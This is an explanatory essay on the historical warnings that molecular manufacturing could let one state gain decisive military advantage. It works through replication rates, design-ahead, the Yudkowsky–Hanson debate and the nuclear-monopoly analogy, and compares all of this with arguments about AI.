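# Decisive military advantage from molecular manufacturing: the early warnings and the comparison with AI

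## What is molecular manufacturing, and who warned of its military use?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products to an atomically exact design. Computer-controlled machines, far too small to see, would put molecules in chosen places and bond them there until the product was complete. It is also called atomically precise manufacturing or molecular nanotechnology. It does not exist, and Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, acknowledge that it may not be feasible. From 1986 to the late 2000s, a small group of writers asked what armies would do with it. They feared an arms race too fast for anyone to control, or a single state with power over all the others. People now cite much the same fear as one reason to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a special case among technologies, so the older warnings are relevant to that debate.

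### How it is supposed to work

Molecular manufacturing is based on positional assembly, in which a tiny device grips a reactive molecule, carries it to a site on the workpiece and holds it there until it bonds, then fetches the next. In ordinary chemistry, the chemist chooses the ingredients and conditions but lets the molecules collide in a fluid, without steering each one to a particular spot. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who developed most of the theory, set targets for these devices in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Each would place molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and perform more than a million operations a second. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, repeats these figures. For lay readers, the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a 1991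 chapter by Drexler and his co-authors, compares the process to an automated factory with conveyor belts and robot arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster.

The design changed early on. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the popular book that made him well known, Drexler called the basic machine an assembler. It would be small and mobile, and able to bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, so assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. They would multiply into great numbers and then cooperate to build a large product.

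Drexler soon gave up this scheme. In the letter that opens the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that further study had shown it to be needlessly complex and inefficient. *Nanosystems* replaced it with what people came to call a nanofactory, a fixed box, desktop-sized or larger, that takes in simple chemicals and passes molecules along rows of tiny machines that stay inside it. A data file specifies the product, as with a 3D printer. Drexler compares the nanofactory to a computer, which could replace the typewriter, the darkroom and the record player because all of their work can be reduced to patterns of bits. A nanofactory would do the same for patterns of matter. He estimates that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of goods in hours or less.

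No part of a nanofactory copies itself, but the whole factory can make another. Open Philanthropy explains that it would most likely do this by producing several separate pieces that fit together. *Nanosystems* puts the time for a production system to double its own capital stock at under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. The assembler and the nanofactory can therefore both build more productive capacity from common materials, which is the one property they share that alarmed people who thought about war. The generality matters too, since a factory that makes laptops from one file could make drones from another.

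### The other nanotechnology

Most of what is called nanotechnology today has little to do with atomically precise manufacturing. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme dating from 2001, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions between about 1 and 100 nanometres. Carbon nanotubes, very fine particles and coatings all fit that definition, but none of them is a programmable way of making large objects, so none counts as atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy left them out of its review because it knew of no argument that they could cause a global catastrophe. The initiative's budget for 2015 was more than $1.5 billion, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards atomically precise manufacturing anywhere.

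Drexler says the meaning of "nanotechnology" shifted because researchers already working on small particles and thin films found that using the name multiplied interest in their work. In his account, they then had every reason to disown the stranger ideas that the public associated with the word. Drexler was on one side of this quarrel and was hurt by it, but its practical implications are not in dispute. A large nanotechnology budget is not evidence of progress towards a nanofactory, and warnings about nanofactories do not apply to coatings. Treder and Phoenix begin *Small Machines, Big Choices* by distinguishing molecular manufacturing from "most nanotechnologies" as a likely source of global catastrophic risk.

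### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for the more extreme of the two fears, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from later writing about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". This definition is demanding enough to exclude a state that could destroy every rival but would perish in the attempt. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the advantage is also relative to what everyone else has, so a weapon that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve very little now.

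Bostrom has also described a different situation that is easily confused with this one. The abstract of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* mentions arms races "in which whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage". In such a race, the two sides may be exactly matched until one of them strikes. A decisive strategic advantage in the 2014 sense comes from being far enough ahead, and it lasts. The writers on molecular manufacturing worried about both situations, in varying proportions. They had no settled term for either, but some of them described a decisive strategic advantage more than twenty years before Bostrom defined it.

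### Who gave the warnings

Drexler came first, with *Engines of Creation*, a book for the general public. In the same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit to promote the technology and prepare for it. He was an enthusiast, but he thought he had a duty to tell readers about the risks too. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) recalled his fear that people would be so taken with the benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that they would ignore the dangers. The third part of *Engines of Creation* therefore opens with a chapter called "Engines of Destruction". He is now at the research organisation RAND Europe and, according to his *About the Author* page, works on the geopolitics of advanced AI.

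In 1991 Drexler and Peterson, with Gayle Pergamit, published *Unbounding the Future*, another book for lay readers. It discusses war only briefly, but its chapter *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* calls the prospect of a nanotechnology arms race "terrifying" because a state could go from a working prototype of a weapon to mass production in a matter of days. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit took some comfort from the end of the Cold War.

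A later chapter, *Policy and Prospects*, tells a story of how things might still go wrong. Japan builds the first device, Europe and then the United States follow, and commercial rivalry keeps the work secret. No great power is particularly hostile. But military strategists who play through the possibilities keep finding ways for a technologically superior power to make "a safe, preemptive move" against all its opponents at once. Defences look possible in principle "but not in time". This amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, though the chapter does not use the term. It is only a story, however, and the chapter does not work through any of the moves that alarm the strategists.

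The most senior military figure to take up the subject was Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who addressed a Foresight Institute conference in 1995. The article *Nano-tech* quotes him as saying that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power. But his stated worry was that ill-informed policy makers might adopt regulations that held back useful commerce and let those outside the rules gain "an irrevocable advantage".

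Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the most detailed military analysis of the group, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for the 1997 conference in the same series. He trained as an experimental physicist and later moved towards arms control, with a research post in science and global security at Princeton, according to The New Atlantis' page on *Mark Gubrud*. He wrote the paper for the Foresight crowd, but he was criticizing the Pentagon, whose planning papers of the time promised lasting American dominance through better technology. Gubrud thought this was an illusion. He granted that a state with a big enough lead in molecular manufacturing might disarm every rival, but he argued that no state was likely to get such a lead, and he feared a contest between near equals instead.

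The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) turned the warning into a campaign. Chris Phoenix, an inventor who wrote on nanomedicine, and Mike Treder, who had managed technology and communications companies, founded it in December 2002. In its launch announcement, CRN described its role as mainly educational (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003), and it appealed to policy makers as well as the public. When asked in an interview called *Revolution in a Box* what "responsible" meant, CRN returned to the same two fears. It put forestalling a new arms race first and preventing a monopoly by one nation, bloc or corporation second.

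CRN was tiny but produced a fair amount of work. In August 2005 it formed a Global Task Force of outside contributors, and in March 2006 a peer-reviewed Swiss journal published the task force's first eleven essays, including pieces by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the novelist David Brin (*New nanotechnology analysis*, 2006). Treder and Phoenix also wrote the nanotechnology chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. In *CRN at Five Years Old* (2008), Treder was still asking what the group should achieve in its next five years. CRN seems to have faded after that. Open Philanthropy listed it as operating in 2015, but with no revenue or assets on record.

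These warnings were not independent of each other. Drexler co-founded the institute whose conferences hosted Jeremiah and Gubrud, and he and Phoenix wrote together. All of them started from Drexler's engineering, so their agreement that the machines would be militarily powerful is little evidence that the machines would work. Their disagreements are more informative because they accept the same technical premises. Gubrud, for example, disagrees with the 1991 scenario about whether anyone could get far enough ahead.

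### Gray goo

The military worry about molecular manufacturing concerns what governments would deliberately do with factories that stay in place and work exactly as designed. Most people who have heard of any danger from nanotechnology have instead heard of gray goo, the accidental escape of a self-copying machine that feeds on its natural surroundings. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints Drexler's 1986 description of tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

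The 1991 book had already said that the chief danger "isn't accidents, but abuse". It quoted the computer scientist Ralph Merkle on why nobody would build a goo-like machine for industry. A bacterium has to make all twenty amino acids for itself because it lives in a hostile world. A machine in a factory gets its parts delivered, so the ability to make them from scratch would only waste time and energy, as would a car's ability to forage for fuel in the forest.

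CRN listed what a goo robot would need in *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003), a press release answering an article in that day's *New York Times Magazine*. Besides copying itself, the robot would have to survive outdoors, move around, turn whatever it found into raw material and power, and carry a computer large enough to hold its complete blueprint. A nanofactory needs none of these abilities, so it could not acquire them by malfunctioning. CRN thought non-replicating weapons were a greater and more immediate danger than gray goo.

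In 2004, Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe exponential manufacturing", which the Institute of Physics publicised under the heading "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths". Drexler summarised the paper as showing that manufacturing without self-replicating machines is simpler and more efficient, so nobody has an incentive to do the hard work of building a runaway replicator ("grey goo"). The *Sydney Morning Herald* reported that he and Phoenix called powerful non-replicating weapons "a far more serious danger". Drexler complained that talk of goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

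Military dangers were ranked above gray goo in print in 1991, a decade before the federal programme began, so the ranking did not begin as a response to the embarrassment gray goo later caused. Drexler blamed gray goo for turning American funders against molecular manufacturing altogether. When Phoenix listed the risks for the Federation of American Scientists in August 2003, he also put an unstable arms race first and gray goo fourth, according to the Kurzweil Library's summary, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). Neither man called gray goo impossible. Open Philanthropy reports that Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make it one day, but only after the other dangers had arrived. Gubrud dismissed the deliberate version, self-copying "genocide germs", as risky for their makers and useless against an enemy whose war machine did not depend on people. He found the sheer mass of weaponry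 that states might produce the most threatening part of an arms race.

### Two questions

The warning was sound only if the machines are possible, a small lead could have grown into overwhelming force, and rivals could not have stopped that growth.

The other question is whether molecular manufacturing undercuts the case for treating AI as unique. Some technology optimists, including the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who advocates defensive acceleration (d/acc), want most technology to move faster but make an exception for AI, partly because it could give one group power that nobody else can check. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", long before it was common, and argued that advanced AI could produce essentially the same military dilemmas even if assemblers never worked. If he was right, mature molecular manufacturing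 should get the same exception.

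## How was a small lead supposed to become overwhelming force?

Drexler gave the first answer in "Engines of Destruction", the eleventh chapter of *Engines of Creation*. Assemblers copy themselves, so a state that built the first one could have vast numbers within days. It could then reproduce existing weapons in much better materials and build new ones its engineers had designed in advance. Drexler concluded that this state could create a "decisive military force", perhaps not overnight but faster than anyone had before. He expected advanced AI to help with the engineering beforehand and the planning and fighting afterwards.

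Gubrud and Phoenix later put numbers on several parts of this argument. All of their figures are estimates for machines that nobody has built.

### Factories that make factories

A single molecular machine would build too slowly to be of much use. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that a machine placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to make a gram of material. Machines that copy themselves get round this. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagines a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. It would make only 36 copies in ten hours by itself, but because each copy also makes copies, there would be over 68 billion replicators by then. If the doubling continued, they would outweigh the Earth after two days, though Drexler pointed out that the chemicals would run out long before that.

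Suppose two states have identical factories and put all their output into building more of them, but one state starts earlier. If its lead is L and the doubling time is T, it gets L/T extra doublings. Its capacity is then 2^(L/T) times the follower's, and that ratio holds as long as both grow freely. Gubrud made a similar point in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he wrote that each lost generation of replicators would mean roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces. He thought the replication time might be as short as 15 minutes. At that rate, a six-hour lead would allow 24 extra doublings, giving the leader about 17 million times the follower's capacity.

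That figure depends almost entirely on the 15 minutes. Phoenix considered a production cycle of that length and thought it might be "overly aggressive". He noted that Drexler's factory design in *Nanosystems* could copy itself in one hour, but it relied on more advanced machinery. He settled on three hours for his own design, which he called "plausible, though not defensible". His tabletop factory would make about 4 kilograms of diamond in each cycle. But the factory would weigh about 9 kilograms and would need an extra cycle to cope with radiation damage to its smallest parts, so it would take 9 to 12 hours to copy itself. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* (1999) described a deliberately simple system that would need about 28 hours.

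The table below applies the formula to each estimate, on the assumption that nothing limits growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Advantage from a six-hour lead | Advantage from a five-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | 15 minutes | 17 million to one | Supplies run out first |
| Drexler, *Engines of Creation* | 1,000 seconds | 3 million to one | Supplies run out first |
| Drexler, *Nanosystems* | 1 hour | 64 to one | Supplies run out first |
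| Phoenix | 12 hours | 1.4 to one | 1,024 to one |
| Hall | 28 hours | 1.2 to one | 20 to one |

With Phoenix's factory, a six-hour lead gives very little advantage. Gubrud expected early systems, which are the ones a leading state would have, to be slower than his 15 minutes and to need special facilities, such as vats of fluid. Even so, five days is a tiny lead by historical standards. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union.

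Gubrud also thought exactly matched technologies were unrealistic and expected one side's replicators to reproduce faster. The gap would then keep widening even if neither side had a head start. If one state doubles its capacity every 12 hours and the other every 15, and they start at the same time with equal capacity, the faster one has 16 times the capacity of the other after ten days.

### Where the growth stops

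Gubrud expected the race to slow once each side began to run out of matter and energy, which he thought might take only a few hours. That limit considerably changes how large an advantage a small lead could produce.

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that capacity doubles every 12 hours, one state has a five-day lead, and both states have enough resources to support the same maximum capacity. While both are growing, the leader has 1,024 times the follower's capacity. When the leader reaches the maximum, it stops growing, but the follower keeps doubling.

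| Days after the leader reaches its ceiling | Leader's capacity relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to one |
| 1 | 256 to one |
| 2 | 64 to one |
| 3 | 16 to one |
| 4 | 4 to one |
| 5 | Equal |

The leader's military advantage therefore lasts about as long as its lead, unless the leader uses that advantage to stop the follower from catching up. Whether a government could or would do that depends on nuclear weapons and politics as well as manufacturing capacity.

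Stockpiling finished weapons makes the leader's advantage last somewhat longer. Suppose each side builds only factories until it reaches the ceiling and only weapons after that. Five days after the leader reaches its ceiling, it has stockpiled five days of full output and the follower has nothing. After another five days the ratio is two to one, and it keeps shrinking. Unequal ceilings matter more in the long run. A state with three times the energy and raw materials ends up three times as strong, regardless of who started first.

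Phoenix's energy figures suggest how soon a state would reach its ceiling. He estimated that his factory would use 140 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product and give off about 200 kilowatts of heat. One factory would be easy to power, but a one-gigawatt power station could run only about 5,000 of them. A single factory that doubled every 12 hours would reach that number in a little over six days. Together, the 5,000 factories would make about 160 tonnes of product a day. That is a lot of equipment from one power station, but it is far from the runaway growth in Drexler's bottle.

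The factories could also make their own power supply. Phoenix thought a lightweight solar collector could produce as much energy as it took to make in a few days. But once a state had used up its existing electricity, its production could grow only as fast as its collectors, so it would double in days instead of hours. If each doubling took three days, a five-day lead would give an advantage of only about three to one.

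These figures are for a primitive factory, and Phoenix made the energy estimate deliberately conservative. Gubrud expected more advanced systems to be very fast and highly efficient. But the argument about a small lead concerns the first weeks after the breakthrough, when a state would be using primitive systems.

Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, so the factory also needs cooling. For the tabletop model, Phoenix proposed using a fluid carrying tiny capsules of ice, flowing at a little under two litres a second. In "Military Implications of Molecular Manufacturing", an essay for the web portal Nanotechnology Now, he wrote that individual factories should scale up to at least a ton an hour, though they might need significant cooling capacity. At 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a factory making a ton an hour would have to remove about 140 megawatts of heat.

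Raw material looks like less of an obstacle. The products would consist mostly of carbon, and Gubrud thought most countries had enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history. But he expected early systems to need more specialised feedstocks, and the chemical plants that supply these would have to expand along with the factories.

Drexler expected raw materials, at about a dollar a kilogram, to be the main cost of production. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, Phoenix's factory would use $14 of electricity per kilogram, so Drexler must have had a much more efficient machine in mind. Either way, the products would be extremely cheap by military standards.

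Exponential growth might also not begin straight away. *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), a set of notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records Phoenix's view that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. But he thought the need for sufficiently strong and conductive materials could especially delay this kind of manufacturing. There might first be a period of five to ten years in which machines could place only billions of molecules a second, which is too slow to make anything large quickly.

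### Designs that are ready before the factory

An army with a thousand factories would still need designs for what to build in them. Drexler's solution was "design-ahead". Engineers usually have trouble designing for a technology that does not exist yet because they do not know how its parts will behave. But an assembler's parts are atoms, and physicists already know a great deal about how atoms behave. Drexler therefore thought engineers could use computer models to design many products years in advance, then start production as soon as they had a working assembler.

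Phoenix applied the same idea to the factory itself. Someone who had built a single assembler would still have to work up to a tabletop factory through dozens of intermediate versions, each with about twice the capacity of the one before. He estimated that fabricating them all would take about 40 days if "every design works correctly the first time". In a 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists, he allowed a few months to build and debug a factory that engineers had designed in advance. The factory and its products might then arrive "well under a year" after the first assembler.

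He also proposed making the products easier to design by having engineers work with a small set of standard blocks, each 200 nanometres across and able to hold a motor or a simple computer. They would not need to think about individual atoms, just as programmers do not need to think about transistors. This makes design-ahead more believable for repetitive products, such as displays or large arrays of computers. It helps less with a complete weapon, whose parts have to work together in conditions the designer may not have foreseen.

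The argument that a small lead could be decisive depends heavily on design-ahead. Suppose the leader has its first factory five days before the follower but then needs six months to develop a useful weapon. Both states will reach their production ceilings long before either has such a weapon, so the five days will hardly matter. If the leader's designs are ready when its factory is, and they work, the lead could matter enormously.

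The follower can prepare designs too. Design-ahead shortens the time between having a factory and having an arsenal for both sides, and it favours the leader only because the leader can use its designs first. GiveWell's notes record Phoenix's view that a secret government programme could develop several component technologies at once and prepare its designs in advance, possibly with no outward warning. A rival that did not know it was in a race would have less reason to prepare its own designs.

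### Cheap prototypes

The next step in the argument is that engineers could quickly correct designs that failed. *The Spiral of Capability*, another chapter of the 1991 book by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, which the Foresight Institute hosts online, compares spaceflight with software. Trying out a new idea in spaceflight can take years or even decades, but programmers can test theirs in minutes or hours. Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit expected work with molecular machines to be reasonably fast even in its early days.

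The futurist Brian Wang applied this to fighter aircraft in the same issue of Nanotechnology Now as Phoenix's essay. He wrote that the United States chooses one compromise from several detailed proposals, then spends billions of dollars and about five years on a single prototype. With nanofactories, it could build them all at little extra cost and compare them in trials. Phoenix estimated that engineers might test a new type of aircraft about ten times faster and more cheaply than they could when he wrote. For very small devices, he suggested making millions with slight variations, keeping the best and repeating the process, so that engineers could improve a design without fully understanding the physics. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Treder wrote that he expected cheap, rapid prototyping to let states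 optimise weapons more quickly than they could in the nuclear age.

If this is right, the leader's weapons would be better as well as more numerous. But fast prototyping can also erase a lead. Wang warned that nanofactories "are not a finish line" and that faster development would allow "leapfrogging shifts in capabilities", so a follower with better engineers might overtake the leader. Phoenix left open whether partly automated research would give the side with better software an overwhelming advantage.

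Testing would also remain slower than manufacture. A factory that could make an engine in three hours would not shorten a thousand-hour endurance test. Engineers could run many tests at once or rely on simulation, but they could not be sure how a weapon would perform against an enemy whose weapons were new and secret.

### Better materials and computers

Phoenix expected the products themselves to be far better than today's. In his military essay, he wrote that, as a rule of thumb, human-scale objects should weigh 100 to 1,000 times less than their current versions, and that designers could add water as ballast to anything inconveniently light. His design paper gives diamond a tensile strength of 90 to 225 gigapascals, against roughly 1 to 6 for steel, and makes the more cautious claim of at least a tenfold weight saving. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times also assumes smaller motors and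 cleverer construction.

In 2003 the fastest computer in the world, Japan's Earth Simulator, filled a large building and used about 13 megawatts. Phoenix calculated that a molecular computer with the same raw processing power would need two watts and fit inside a cubic millimetre. If he was right, a state could put a supercomputer in every piece of equipment at almost no extra cost.

Lighter equipment would partly make up for the limits on energy. If equipment weighed a hundredth of what it does now, the 160 tonnes a day from one power station would do the work of 16,000 tonnes of today's equipment. This overstates the gain, since better manufacturing makes the structure and machinery lighter but not the fuel or cargo. Phoenix also acknowledged that the energy needed for construction was uncertain by at least a factor of ten, and that passive products such as armour might not be worth making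 this way.

Better materials and computers would give a state a huge advantage over an enemy with conventional forces, but a much smaller one over a rival five days behind, which would soon be making the same things. So the argument about a small lead depends on fast copying, working designs, and some way to use all the new equipment without finding people to operate it, and not really on Phoenix's more spectacular performance figures.

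### Production and fighting without people

Gubrud thought that people, not materials or technology, set the scale of industry and war today. Even workers who believe that the enemy is evil get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest. They may also resist "being herded into senseless wars". A military that could replace people would lose a practical limit on its size and a political limit on its use. Phoenix similarly wrote in Nanotechnology Now that a force with developed molecular manufacturing should not need to field soldiers, because its machines would run by remote control or partly on their own.

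A nanofactory would replace the workers on an assembly line, but a state would still need people to obtain supplies, inspect and move the equipment, plan operations and command them. If the leader had 1,024 times the follower's production but no more operators than before, most of its new equipment would sit idle. *The Spiral of Capability* lists distribution and training among the costs that would remain when production became cheap. The leader would also have to use some of its five days to get its forces to where they were needed before the follower caught up.

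Gubrud relied on AI to close this gap. He wrote that the whole build-up could be automatic "with the addition of advanced computation", at about the level of human intelligence. He thought the fastest replicators might then take as little as a day to get from the first production systems to an arsenal limited only by matter and energy. He also noted that any fully automated industry could in principle reproduce itself, even with ordinary machinery, though much more slowly.

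Gubrud cared whether assemblers or advanced AI came first. If assemblers came first, people would still be doing much of the designing and organising, and the world might have time to understand what was happening. If advanced AI came first, he expected the step from breakthrough to full-scale deployment of assemblers to be "too swift to control".

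## Could the first state to build it have dominated the rest?

Drexler thought it could, at least for a time. He expected the "leading force", his name for whichever state or group of states first developed assemblers, to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage" and to use it to stop anyone else from catching up. If it held back, its rivals would eventually build assemblers too and it would lose its advantage. To stop them, besides amassing equipment, the leading force would have to find its rivals' laboratories, close them or take them over, and survive any retaliation, including a nuclear attack.

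### The case for domination

In the 1991 scenario on the Foresight Institute's website, where strategists keep finding safe ways to strike first, Japan's lead is very short. Its secrecy "scarcely delays the diffusion of the basic technology", because one successful demonstration persuades even short-sighted funding agencies elsewhere to back the same goal. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles, and the United States follows a year later.

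A missile shield would help make a first strike safe. In the scenario, even a leak-proof shield looks practical for defenders with vastly superior technology and a thousandfold cost advantage in building military equipment. But a cost advantage that large could exist only against opponents who still relied on the old factories, and in the scenario three powers get assemblers in quick succession. The strategists' fears make more sense if one power goes from a laboratory device to full-scale manufacturing well before the others. The story ends before any power reaches full-scale manufacturing, with neither negotiations nor weapons development clearly ahead.

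Treder imagined a war fought with molecular manufacturing in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel* (2006). He borrowed an example from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, which describes how the Spanish conquistador Francisco Pizarro, with 169 men, overwhelmed an Inca army of 80,000 in a single day in 1532. Diamond attributed the victory to guns, steel and horses, along with infectious disease, ships, centralised political organisation and writing. Treder thought molecular manufacturing could give a modern attacker an equivalent of each, and that the United States might fall as easily as the Incas had. If only one side had the technology, the war might end very quickly and leave the victor "in total command of the world". If both sides had it, he expected a longer war that could cause billions of casualties.

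The Inca example shows what a very large gap in technology can do, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a small one. Europe and the Americas had developed separately for thousands of years, so the Incas had no chance to copy Spanish weapons and no means of striking back at Spain. Pizarro also arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and found local allies, and even then the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572. The quick victory Treder described depends on only one side having molecular manufacturing, but Gubrud disputed that assumption.

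People who warned of domination could also cite Admiral Jeremiah's remark about the balance of power, which he made while arguing against clumsy regulation in the speech that *Nano-tech* quotes. He feared that an "irrevocable advantage" would go to whoever escaped the rules, which would not necessarily be the first state to build a nanofactory. "Irrevocable" is a much stronger word than Drexler's "temporary", and the advantage would be irrevocable only if its holder went on to suppress everyone else.

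### Rivals close behind

Gubrud accepted that a state with a big enough lead could disarm its rivals. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he added that it might do so with few casualties if nobody used nuclear weapons. But he did not expect any state to get that far ahead.

Gubrud's main reason was the cost of arriving early. Researchers all over the world were doing the underlying work in nanoelectronics, biotechnology and chemistry, and he thought the price of an assembler project probably rose steeply the sooner a country wanted to finish. He gave no figures, but suppose a project would cost $5 billion at the time when several countries could manage it, and finishing each year earlier doubled the price. A three-year lead would then cost $40 billion, and a five-year lead $160 billion. Countries that could not afford anything like the Manhattan Project might still build an assembler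 soon after the leader, because the price would fall every year.

Gubrud concluded that even an all-out national effort would gain a few years at most, and he doubted that anyone would make the effort. The Manhattan Project had started in response to an obvious threat. Without one, he expected scepticism to keep budgets small and tied to immediate commercial returns, so the industry would develop in several countries at once. Phoenix predicted in Nanotechnology Now that relatively small groups would be able to afford their own programme within a few years of the first success.

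This is a good argument against a lead of decades, but a much weaker one against a lead of two or three years, which would be ample at the growth rates Gubrud suggested. A great power that thought its survival was at stake could also afford $160 billion. Gubrud conceded that a very large budget might be warranted if governments understood the technology's significance, but he was in effect predicting that they would not. He also assumed that a race would begin once assemblers seemed to be about five years' work away, which would happen only if other states noticed. Phoenix thought that one or more secret programmes might already exist.

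So the leading state might well have had enough time to build an arsenal. Gubrud's remaining objection was political. The state's government would have to decide, within those few years, whether to "impose a world order that prevents the rise of a competitor". He doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal, and he thought democratic leaders would probably refuse to start even a non-nuclear war against a large country that had not provoked them. Meanwhile, the potential targets would be hurrying to catch up.

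### Doing without the world economy

A state could turn a short lead into a long one if its project advanced faster than the rest of the world put together. In November 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether this was possible.

Yudkowsky began his essay "Total Nano Domination" by asking why no country had used computers to take over the world, given how often people use computers to build better ones. He answered that each group makes only a small part of what it relies on. A software company buys its chips and electricity, and cannot improve either. In the preceding essay, he had calculated that if a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up its progress by only 0.5%.

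Molecular manufacturing might remove that limit. Atoms of the same element are identical, so the environment is full of what Yudkowsky called "perfectly machined spare parts". A factory that could make solar cells could also supply its own power. A group with such a factory could stop buying from the outside world, and each improvement it made would speed up the next.

But Yudkowsky did not think this settled the matter. He imagined a hundred groups working on self-copying machines, one of which succeeds a week before the others. Robert Freitas, who studies molecular machines, had calculated that some kinds of replicator could spread across the Earth in two days. Yudkowsky pointed out that the group would still need weapons or some other means of governing people, and that a week might be nowhere near enough unless somebody had already published fully debugged designs.

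He also denied that self-copying would arrive all at once. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If each new factory needs one of these chips and suppliers deliver 1,000 a day, the leader can add no more than 1,000 factories a day, however quickly it makes everything else. By the time one country could make the whole machine, others would be close, and all of them would still have their nuclear missiles.

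Yudkowsky thought a gradual, shared ascent was possible mainly because design is difficult. He considered the assumptions in *Nanosystems* properly cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a failed part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still need an immense amount of work to make it do what they want. This is a serious objection to design-ahead, and Yudkowsky was otherwise quite willing to believe the machines could work.

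In his next example, a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner conquer the world, even if the owner were the Soviet Union, because nobody there could make the chips. A future nanofactory might make conquest possible if it came with a library of finished designs. If its owner still failed, it would be because it lacked new designs or was slow to use them, since it would have enough factories. Yudkowsky then imagined a state that ran copies of human researchers on nanocomputers at ten thousand times human speed, so that an hour's lead was worth about a year of research. He said he did not really believe in this future, but used it to argue that races become less stable as each competitor takes over more of its own supply chain and research.

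Hanson replied the same day with extracts from an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999), which had accused futurists of expecting far too much self-sufficiency. He thought people still pictured society as a small tribe that makes everything for itself, when the modern world had become rich by doing the opposite. In the past, isolated regions grew more slowly than connected ones.

Hanson applied this to nanofactories with rough economics. About 15% of GDP went on manufacturing, but only about 5% went on its physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and control over atoms would directly make only that 5% cheap. To make the rest cheap, a factory would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors without people, which he thought would need far more advanced AI than existed. He accepted that self-sufficient factories were physically possible but doubted that people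 would choose them over the benefits of trade.

In the comments, Yudkowsky argued that a sealed molecular factory would be unusually easy to automate, because no people would be inside it and its parts would behave very regularly. He added that the number of operations would make automation essential, as it is in a computer chip. Even so, he expected human operators to disappear gradually. Hanson agreed that the change would be gradual, but said that automated factories might still specialise and send each other components. Yudkowsky replied that computers do most of their own work instead of sending it to distant specialised processors, even though sending data costs almost nothing. Hanson thought this showed only what suited present conditions.

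Hanson's argument is strong against the idea that a laboratory or company could take over the world, but weaker against a great power, which already contains much of the division of labour that a small group would lack. A large country could also accept inefficient home production for a few years if it expected to gain military supremacy, as countries often do in wartime. Yudkowsky (1999) made a similar point about size when he first discussed the essay with Hanson on a mailing list. He thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and that a large country was more likely. If a small laboratory made the breakthrough, he expected that more than one great power might get hold of it.

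Hanson partly agreed in "Total Tech Wars", a post he wrote two days after the first exchange. He granted that a group that saw itself in a total war might refuse to cooperate with anyone and turn its breakthrough into "an overwhelming military advantage". But he thought such wars were partly self-fulfilling, since one group's belief in them forces others to prepare, and he complained that governments habitually overestimate the advantage of moving first. Neither man gave a reason to expect one project to get ahead of the rest of the world simply because it could place atoms precisely. Such a project would also need nearly complete automation and a way to produce working designs much faster than everyone else.

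### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had the kind of lead that these writers were discussing. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. Some people proposed using this monopoly to coerce the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued for threatening war if the Soviet government refused international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed such control at the United Nations in 1946, but it did not threaten war when the Soviet government rejected the proposal. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States still had its monopoly, and it responded with an airlift.

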